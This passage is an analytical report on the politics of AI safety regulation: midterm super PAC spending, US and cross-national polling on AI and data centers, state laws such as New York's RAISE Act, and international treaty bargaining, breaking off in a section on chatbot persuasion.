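| **A few get the benefits** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight, as in disputes between unions and employers | Client politics: the winners lobby and hardly anyone resists, as with a subsidy for one industry |
| **Many share the benefits** | Entrepreneurial politics: an organized industry resists a rule that helps everyone a little, as with car safety standards | Majoritarian politics: nobody has much reason to organize, as with public pensions |

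AI safety law, like car safety law, mostly places costs on a few companies and spreads benefits across the public. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five developers $200 million and save the country's 340 million people $5 billion in damage. The benefits would be five times the costs, but each person would gain only about $15. A developer who thinks lobbying can cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points can sensibly spend up to $20 million on it. A citizen who could raise the rule's chances by the same amount would gain an expected $1.50, and no citizen acting alone can do that.

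Wilson thought such laws pass when a policy entrepreneur, usually a politician or campaigner, uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public and put the industry on the defensive. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress in 2026, comes close to fitting this description.

AI differs from Wilson's pattern in that some of the concentrated money supports regulation. Two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) opposed each other in the midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and one national standard. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million.

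The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $20 million contribution to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while governments set AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network himself. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the spending, told WYSU that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. A company may back safeguards out of conviction, or because it already takes precautions that a law would force on its competitors. The motive makes little political difference, since the diffuse public interest in safeguards now has a wealthy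 sponsor.

### What the election money achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua. Most of it went into the primaries, and the largest share of that went into the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, where Bores was running. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on him at $21.3 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, while Fortune (2026) reports $8 million and $19 million. Bores lost, although his supporters outspent his opponents by about two to one in both accounts.

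The winner, Micah Lasher, then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, so the $8 million that Leading the Future spent opposing one supporter of regulation did not keep another from winning. The spending may still have helped the group if legislators elsewhere concluded that writing an AI bill invites a multimillion-dollar campaign against them. They would then be less likely to propose one, which is harder to observe than a lost vote.

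The spending also drew attention to AI, which the industry presumably did not want. Bores said that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026), and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that industry-backed groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

Win rates are a poor measure of how much a group's money affected elections. A count from the primary season, published by Rep. Lieu's office, showed that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and only one had lost. Public First's nonprofit had backed candidates in eleven races, and only Bores had lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how easily a group can build such a record, using the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, which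 other industries have copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can gain goodwill and a high win rate by giving modest sums to candidates who were going to win anyway.

The AI networks also mostly avoided close contests in the fall. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The table gives Sataua's figures for some of the closer races in which they did spend.

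| Race | Network | Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied pro-data-center group | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
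| Florida, 25th District | Public First | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |

Most Republicans whom either network supported lost, but Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of these Republicans would have lost without any AI money. South Carolina is the best case for a backlash, because the donation Graham received became an argument against her. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement telling voters that data centers were bankrolling her campaign.

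Stan reports that Leading the Future started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White argues that the crypto networks' influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear of them, and that the results have weakened it. If the same is true of AI, more legislators may now be willing to try to pass a safety law. The industry can still lobby them without voters' support.

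### Whether heavy users are a constituency for AI companies

Car owners, gun owners and homeowners all have organizations that politicians fear. Heavy AI users could become a similar constituency for the AI companies. They make up a third of American adults, they benefit from the product every week, and they would lose something if a rule delayed the next model. In the Morning Consult poll that Washington AI Network released, 43% of the heaviest users said they would be more likely to support a candidate who used AI to write speeches and advertisements, compared with 17% of all adults.

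Heavy users' enthusiasm for AI does not make them a voting bloc. Hardly any of them think the government has regulated AI too much, and they are split evenly between the parties, so neither party gains much by appealing to them. They are also less common among older people, who vote most reliably. According to Annenberg's summer figures, 46% of people aged 30 to 49 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those 65 and older. A safety rule on future models would also affect each user little, because it would not take away the chatbot they already use.

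The companies have kept out of contested races, which also suggests that they do not have millions of loyal voters behind them. People whose livelihoods depend on the newest models, such as programmers who run agents all day, have much more at stake than most users, but there are few of them. If agents spread to accountants, lawyers and small firms, the group with a concentrated interest in fast releases will grow, and it may be easier to organize than today's users.

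### Distrust of the government

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Gottfried and colleagues report that about six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Together with Annenberg's finding that 68% think the government has done too little, these figures imply that at least 35% of adults want more regulation but do not expect the government to regulate well. That is at least half of everyone who wants more. A real bill can easily divide this group, because opponents don't have to defend AI companies and can just ask whether voters want these particular officials in charge of the technology. When Navigator Research gave respondents a list of possible regulators, 17% trusted none of them.

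Exposure seems to have little to do with this distrust. In the 2023 AIMS data, people with more exposure to AI trusted the government slightly more. Distrust is strongly tied to party. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats without confidence in government regulation of AI rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the administration rather than regulation itself. This distrust can reverse after an election, but supporters of one party or the other will always distrust a federal regulator.

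Distrust of Washington has not turned people toward the states. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI, while 15% of each wanted the states to. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership even though they had the least confidence in federal regulation.

### Signals from the parties

Few voters have studied AI policy, and many follow party cues, taking their position from politicians they already support. Rutgers found what looks like a large party-cue effect. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, while confidence among all adults had barely moved.

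AI use is about equally common in both parties, so it cannot explain the reversal. The more likely cause is the Trump administration's decision to build its economic platform around the AI industry, which gave Republicans a reason to feel better about AI and Democrats a reason to feel worse. Rutgers uses volunteer panels, but Pew found a similar pattern in a probability sample. Two years ago, the parties did not differ meaningfully in their confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, 65% of Democrats lacked that confidence, compared with 53% of Republicans.

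Political elites are also sending more partisan signals about AI. Rouhandeh reports that Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, although scores on AI as a whole were mixed across party lines. By late October, groups that favor the industry had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

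Voters have so far followed their parties much more in how they feel about AI than in what they want done about it. Majorities of both parties' voters still favor strict regulation in the Rutgers survey, and 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents want more regulation in Navigator's. But Republican politicians are divided over AI rules, and if most of them began to campaign against safety law in particular, their voters might well turn against it too. Personal experience would do little to prevent this, because people learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from ordinary use.

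### Data centers: a cost people can see

Opinion about data centers shifted quickly in 2026, while opinion about AI in general barely changed. The table shows how Annenberg's results changed between its spring and summer surveys.

| | Spring | Summer | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% | 61% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) |
| Support new data centers in their area | 21% | 14% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
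| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) |
| AI will affect the country negatively | 42% | 39% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) |

Most of the growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%. Opposition increased by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people who answered both times, so people did change their minds. It rose by about the same amount regardless of AI use, from 53% to 64% among non-users and from 48% to 60% among both light and heavy users. It rose more among Republicans (39% to 54%) than among Democrats (57% to 69%), and it went from 41% to 57% among people 65 and older, who vote most reliably.

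On November 3 voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists the approved measures, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Voters also defeated thirteen measures that would have favored data centers or expressed support for them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures had no legal force. Towns vote on data centers only when somebody puts the question on the ballot, so these places were probably more hostile than average. But opposition extends beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction.

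People who live beside a data center know how it could harm them. Trapnell mentions its demand for water and electricity, the noise from its cooling systems and generators, and the land it takes up. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points to anger over utility costs and pollution. Electricity bills connect AI to the cost of living, the issue that voters already put first. In Wilson's terms the costs are concentrated, and neighbors can organize against them locally. Mahoney also describes a fight that Black environmental organizers have already waged for years.

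A town can also restrict data center construction through zoning or a vote, without waiting for Congress or the president. It gives up very little by refusing, since even heavy users of chatbots can keep using them when the computers are in another state. A national safety law that slowed development, however, would delay new models for everyone who wanted them.

Distant risk has none of these advantages. It has no address, no date on which a decision falls due and no monthly bill.

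It is less clear whether anger over data centers helps safety law. Politicians have learned from it that AI can cost them votes. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central theme of his successful Senate campaign and called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". But the simplest response to that anger is a bill about electricity prices. Husted had already sponsored one, meant to keep households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need. Companies can also reduce local opposition by compensating neighbors, which would not address fears of human extinction. In the Morning Consult poll, support for a local data center rose from 34% to 50%, and opposition fell from 47% to 24%, when respondents considered a package that included lower electricity bills, 500 jobs and school funding.

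### Why two polls disagree about heavy users

Two-thirds of the heaviest AI users in the Morning Consult poll supported a local data center, compared with 17% of heavy users in Annenberg's summer poll. The polls defined heavy use differently, but that explains only part of the gap, because their results also differ for everyone else.

Morning Consult interviewed people in late May, between Annenberg's two waves. Support among all adults should then have been somewhere between 14% and 21%. Morning Consult found 34%. If the heaviest users were 18% of its sample and two-thirds of them were in favor, then among the remaining 82% support was still about

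(34 − 0.18 × 67) / 0.82 ≈ 27%

The whole poll is friendlier to data centers than Annenberg's, and timing can't be the reason.

The answer options account for some of the gap between the two polls. Annenberg lets people say that they neither support nor oppose a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer. In the Morning Consult poll only 19% are neither for nor against, so some lukewarm people may have been counted as supporters. But among people who took a side, support is still much higher in the Morning Consult poll (42%) than in Annenberg's (19% to 30%).

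Careless respondents, who tend to agree with everything, could inflate support among heavy users in particular. Raising a true 17% to two-thirds would require about 11% of the whole sample to be careless respondents who all falsely claimed to be heavy users. Pew's trap questions caught similar numbers of careless respondents in volunteer panels, but such respondents are unlikely to all choose the same false answer. The most likely explanation is a combination of careless respondents, a question without an attractive middle option, and a group of very frequent users who really are more supportive than Annenberg's broader category.

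Annenberg's figure deserves more weight because it comes from a probability sample, Annenberg publishes the full question and results, and heavy users' answers shifted about as much as everyone else's. Local ballot results also fit it better.

### Where safety law stands in December 2026

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), but none has become a general safety law. The most ambitious bipartisan attempt came in June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) describes their 269-page draft, which would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three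 years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026).

Some states have gone further. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies three with laws on the most powerful models: California, New York and Illinois. These laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, not licensing or limits on development.

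| State | Law | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | Since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | From 2027 |

New York's AI safety law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). All developers of these models must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The dangers covered include help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks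 without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that fines under the RAISE Act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a company with $500 million in revenue. The state opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

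The incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law. That may be sensible, since a report could describe a weakness that others might exploit. But it means the reports won't by themselves tell voters when something has gone wrong. Wilson's policy entrepreneurs need a public scandal, and officials may learn of a near-disaster that the public never hears about.

California enacted its law in September 2025, before Navigator's poll in which 7% of Americans named AI as a top issue. A safety law can evidently pass without high salience if a determined legislator takes it up in a state controlled by one party. But low salience probably makes the law weaker. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied against them, at a time when few voters were paying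 attention. How much the remaining provisions achieve depends on the state's officials, whose choices, Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, will affect AI governance well beyond California.

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard could follow. Smith also notes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. A Republican president can veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a federal safety law will probably need support from both parties. The compromise proposed in June exchanged audits for a freeze on state laws, and overriding state AI laws was the least popular idea the AI Policy Institute tested with voters that month.

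## How exposure and attitudes differ between countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, though they are not its heaviest users. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared 25 countries using Pew Research Center surveys from the first half of 2025. Half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, a share that only Italy matched. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned.

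The table lists eight countries that are exceptions to at least one simple rule. The last column shows the share of people with "a lot" or "some" trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | Heard a lot about AI | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 22% | 55% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 16% | 89% |
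| Japan | 53% | 28% | 16% | 41% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 17% | 70% |
| Britain | 41% | 39% | 13% | 57% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 10% | 22% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 10% | 36% |
| United States | 47% | 50% | 10% | 44% |

Rates of AI use do not explain the differences in concern. By Microsoft's estimates, South Koreans and Americans used AI at almost the same rate in early 2025, when Pew conducted its interviews, but Americans were three times as likely to be mainly concerned about it. South Korea has since moved well ahead in use.

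Britons appear more worried in other polls. In Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026), 62% of Britons said AI products and services made them nervous, compared with an average of 50% across 32 countries, and 29% were excited, compared with 51%. Ipsos asks about the two feelings separately, so one person can report both, whereas Pew asks people to weigh one against the other. Even so, half of Britons told Ipsos that they used AI tools they did not fully trust.

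### Informed countries and informed people

People tend to be slightly more worried about AI in countries where more people have heard a lot about it. In the ten most aware of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, an average of 39% of people were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 30% in the nine least aware. The correlation between awareness and concern across all 25 is about 0.36, which is weak enough to be due to chance. Excluding people who gave no answer on concern, such as a quarter of Indians, narrows the gap from nine points to six.

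Within countries, by contrast, people with more exposure to AI usually view it more favorably. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Greece, 20% of people who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of everyone else. In about half of the countries, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned than people with more.

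Both patterns can hold at once. A country's level of concern is an average of two groups:

concern = s × I + (1 − s) × U

Here s is the share of people who are well informed about AI, I is the share of them who are concerned, and U is the share of everyone else who are concerned. Take two invented countries:

Country A: 0.50 × 40% + 0.50 × 60% = 50%

Country B: 0.15 × 15% + 0.85 × 35% = 32%

Country A is better informed and more worried than Country B, but within each country, informed people are 20 points less likely to be concerned than uninformed people. Concluding from the national totals that information frightens people would be an example of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring how individuals behave from group averages. If information spread in Country B until half its people were well informed, and if it reassured them, concern there would fall to 25% rather than rise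 to Country A's 50%. Whatever makes Country A more worried affects its informed and uninformed people alike, as a weak economy or an unpopular government might.

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyzed World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 countries, of whom 33,803 gave an opinion on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. The best predictor of a favorable answer was a belief that science and technology make the world better. But when the paper grouped countries by values, the group with the least faith in science (Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco) was the most favorable to AI. In that group, 65.7% of those with an opinion thought AI was good, compared with 61.0% in a group of mostly rich and secular places that includes the United States, Sweden and Japan.

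That lead depends partly on leaving out people who said they had not heard of AI, about 17% of the first group and 6% of the second. If they are included, the share who thought AI was good is roughly 54% in the first group (0.825 × 65.7) and 57% in the second (0.942 × 61.0), so the order reverses. The comparison is rough, partly because Morocco's survey recorded nobody who had not heard of AI.

National averages also say little about any one person. The national shares of mainly concerned people in Pew's data have a variance of about 0.0091. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with an average of 34.7% is 0.347 × 0.653, so the part that lies between countries is

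0.0091 / 0.227 ≈ 4%

if every country counts equally. The other 96% is disagreement among people who live in the same country. Other cross-national work fits this. Flanders and Nungsari sorted their respondents into eleven types by values and social position, and the differences between types accounted for only 0.7% of the variation in opinion. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, looked at 20 economies and found mostly small effects of individual traits, according to Flanders and Nungsari's summary.

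Age differences in attitudes can also differ between countries. In Greece, 18% of adults under 35 and 59% of those aged 50 and older were mainly concerned about AI, a gap of 41 points. In the United States the gap was 7 points, and more recent American polls on AI's effect on society find young people more pessimistic than older people. Generalizing from American students to young people elsewhere would get the direction of the age gap wrong in much of the world.

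### Why some countries worry more than others

Economic hopes may help explain why attitudes to AI differ between countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those that most expect it to help their economies. But excitement about AI and optimism about its economic effects are nearly the same attitude, so this explains little. A question about jobs is more specific. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, more than 60% of people in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea and India expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected it to eliminate jobs. Pew surveyed five of the six hopeful countries, and on average 24% of their people were mainly concerned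 about AI, roughly half the American and Canadian levels. The job figures deserve some caution because the chart beside them in the AI Index plots a different question.

Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* suggests that fear of losing work is more prominent in rich countries, where generative AI can do more of the service jobs, and that workers there know enough about information technology to see its dangers. The claim about knowledge is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that well-informed people are more often excited. The claim about job fears needs refining, because Britons seem to fear for the country more than for themselves. Only 22% told Ipsos that they expected AI to replace their job within five years, well below the international average of 35%, but 56% expected it to make the national job market worse.

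Trust in government has better support, because its relationship with attitudes to AI runs in the same direction between countries and within them. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI has a correlation of about −0.51 with the share who are mainly concerned about it. Without India and Greece, the two extremes, the correlation weakens to −0.35. Within 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than those who were mainly concerned. In Greece, 51% of the excited and 16% of the concerned had this trust.

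It is unclear whether people worry less about AI because they trust their government to oversee it, or trust that oversight because they like AI and see little that needs overseeing. Party loyalty also contributes to trust, since supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most countries. Concern can still be common where most people trust their country to regulate AI. In Australia, 65% did, but 49% were mainly concerned about the technology.

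The tone of news coverage might matter more than its volume. Japan had the highest awareness in the survey but below-average concern, so hearing a lot about AI does not by itself make a country worried. In the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, the four English-speaking countries with the most shared media, an average of 46% were mainly concerned, compared with 33% in the other 21 countries. Shared news and social media could explain this gap, but so could many other things these countries have in common. These studies did not measure the tone of coverage, and Italy, Brazil and Greece are as worried as the English-speaking group.

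The way pollsters reach people can also create differences between countries. Pew interviewed people by phone in thirteen countries, where an average of 36% were mainly concerned, and face to face in ten, where the average was 31%. It relied mainly on online questionnaires in the United States and Australia, where about half were mainly concerned. People may admit worries more readily online than to an interviewer. But concern ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy, both polled by phone, so the survey method can explain only a small part of the differences between countries.

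Online panels are less representative in poorer countries, where more people are offline. Stanford HAI describes a University of Melbourne survey in which more than 80% of employees in Nigeria and India said they regularly used AI at work. Microsoft estimated that under 9% of all working-age Nigerians used AI in early 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the Melbourne survey's Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated.

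Pollsters also disagree about Latin America, perhaps for the same reason. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) groups the region with Asia as more positive about AI than Europe and North America. In Pew's survey, an average of 41% of people in Brazil, Argentina and Mexico were mainly concerned, slightly more than the 37% in its ten European countries. Pew interviewed people in these three Latin American countries in person and reached older and less connected people, who worry more. In Brazil, 60% of those aged 50 and older were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of those under 35. Ipsos interviews online, so its Brazilian respondents are probably younger and better connected than Brazilians overall.

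### What people want from international rules

A single government can regulate only the developers it has power over, so several governments may have to agree on rules for advanced AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested what citizens would want from such rules with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Every proposal had three features:

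| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | People's safety | Technological innovation |
| Who writes the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | International | National |

Because chance decides which features appear together, a difference in how often people choose safety proposals must come from the safety feature. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. These figures understate the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in 43% of pairs. When the two differed, the safety proposal must have won about

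(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 ≈ 61%

of the time. The preference for international over national rules was only about a quarter as large, and the same calculation gives international proposals about 53% of direct contests. That is a majority, but not one that would force a reluctant government to negotiate. It was largest for military AI.

The pooled result masks differences between countries. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The United States and China lead AI development, and any treaty on advanced AI would need their agreement, but they were the only two countries surveyed where respondents did not clearly prefer international rules. Respondents in all seven countries favored safety over innovation, although the difference in China was not statistically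 significant (p = 0.072).

About 3,300 respondents correctly answered three factual questions about face recognition, deepfakes and the company Anthropic. These better-informed respondents preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, and had a stronger preference for government rules over self-regulation. Preferences varied more with social position. The advantage of safety over innovation was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Negotiators usually come from the first group, so they may value safety less than the public they represent.

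The experiment has weaknesses, especially where exposure to AI is lowest. It recruited respondents from online panels, so it mostly missed people in India and South Africa who had barely encountered AI. To make up for the shortage of less educated Indians, the researchers counted some of them as more than 17 people each. Only 47% of Indian respondents passed a demanding attention check. The experiment also presented its proposals without trade-offs, whereas in Fathom's survey American support for international cooperation dropped once it meant giving up some national control.

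### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Poushter and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China, compared with 55% who trusted their own country. The median share who distrusted each was 34% for the EU, 48% for the United States and 60% for China.

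These answers mostly reflect people's views of the country and only partly their views of AI. Among Turks with a favorable view of the United States, 57% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Within Europe, trust also varies by party. In Germany, 43% of people who favored the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those who did not. A change of government in Washington or Berlin could therefore shift these figures quickly, even if nothing changed in AI.

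People in countries with less exposure to AI were more likely to trust foreign powers to regulate it. In the nine least aware countries, an average of 44% trusted China and 48% trusted the United States. In the ten most aware, the averages were 19% for China and 32% for the United States (excluding Americans' view of their own country). Half or more trusted both powers in only four countries: Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. These countries are poorer, Pew interviewed face to face in all four, and some have close trade ties with China. There is therefore no reason to think that learning about AI would by itself destroy this trust.

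Some Europeans trust the EU more than their own country to regulate AI. Among Greeks, 38% trusted the EU and 22% trusted Greece. Among Italians, the figures were 42% and 37%. International rules give such people a way around a national regulator they doubt, so they may see giving up sovereignty as a gain. Poles trusted their own country more, with 53% trusting Poland and 44% trusting the EU.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

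In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described international bargaining as a two-level game. A government negotiates with foreign governments, but it also needs support for the agreement from its own legislature, industries and voters. A country's win-set, in Putnam's terms, is the set of agreements that could get enough support at home. A treaty is possible only if the win-sets of all the countries overlap.

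Suppose two countries are negotiating how many months developers must test a powerful model before releasing it. Country A's legislature would accept zero to three months, and Country B's would accept two to nine, so they can agree on two to three. If an accident frightens Country A's voters and its legislature becomes willing to accept up to six months, the countries can agree on two to six. But if Country A's voters come to believe that B will cheat, their legislature may refuse more than one month, because a longer delay would let B get ahead. Then no deal is possible, though most people in both countries want safety rules.

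Fear of AI therefore widens a country's win-set, the range of international agreements it could ratify at home, while distrust of the other side narrows it. Both are common in the United States. Most Americans want safety standards even if these slow development, but 76% do not trust China to regulate AI effectively and 13% do. An American treaty also needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement without that vote, but the next president can abandon it as easily.

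Pew did not survey China, so there is no matching figure for Chinese trust in the United States. The Chinese government does not face competitive elections, which gives it more freedom to sign, but the preference for national rules in the conjoint experiment suggests that refusing would do it little political harm at home. Chinese respondents may also have given answers close to official policy out of caution.

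Pew asked whether China would regulate AI effectively, which is a question about Chinese regulators. Distrust of those regulators is less of an obstacle to a treaty with inspections, because each side could check the other's data centers or test results for itself. It is unclear whether such checks would reassure voters as well as officials. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same agreement with and without inspections.

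Weak support at home can also help a government in negotiations. Putnam noted that a negotiator with a small win-set (few agreements that could be ratified at home) can demand concessions by pointing to what the legislature would reject. American negotiators could truthfully say that their public is not asking for international rules, and use this to push for weaker ones. If both great powers do this, the smaller countries that want international rules will have little influence over what goes into them.

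### Whether low exposure leaves governments free

Where few people know much about AI, a government has room to act. India is the clearest case. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, including 71% who trusted it a lot, but only 46% had heard even a little about AI. So at least 43% of Indian adults trusted the government to regulate something they had not reported hearing of, which reflects confidence in the government in general. An Indian government would probably meet little public resistance whether it signed an AI safety treaty or refused to.

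Where public exposure to AI is low, governments are therefore free to act on safety but under little public pressure to do so. Voters who have not thought about AI will not punish a minister for ignoring it, so the decision falls to officials and organized interests, whose priorities may be investment, access to American chips or good relations with Beijing. Poorer countries are more likely to join rules that others have written, especially in return for money or technology, than to press for strict ones. Most also have no company building the most advanced models, so joining is easy for them but has limited effect.

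Greater exposure to AI does not reliably give governments a reason to regulate it either. South Korea's parliament passed a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, a few months before Pew found its public the least concerned about AI of the 25 countries surveyed. The United States has one of the most concerned publics but no federal AI safety law. Public concern is neither necessary nor sufficient for legislation, and a government with its own motives for regulating can do so before the public asks.

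Public tolerance of AI in countries like India may not last. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a June poll by the British research firm Public First (no relation to the American campaign network), which surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Indonesia. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Stanford HAI found that the share of Indians who said AI products make them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by two points.

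## Who is persuaded by conversations with AI

Public opinion on AI can shift because people learn more about the technology, as may be happening in India. It can also shift because somebody sets out to change it, and chatbots have become very good at changing minds. How vulnerable a group is depends on how often its members talk to a persuasive system and how far each conversation moves them:

vulnerability = persuasive conversations per person × average shift per conversation

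About a quarter of US adults use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Heavy users have more conversations of every kind, but it is less clear whether each conversation persuades them more or less than it persuades a light user.

Suppose a conversation with a persuasive chatbot shifts light users' agreement with a policy by six points on a 100-point scale, but shifts heavy users' agreement by only two because they are used to chatbots.

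| Invented example | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Shift per conversation | 2 points | 6 points |
| Conversations a year with a slanted chatbot that people open themselves | 12 | 2 |
| Total push from that chatbot | 24 points | 12 points |
| Conversations a year with a campaign that texts every voter | 3 | 3 |
| Total push from that campaign | 6 points | 18 points |

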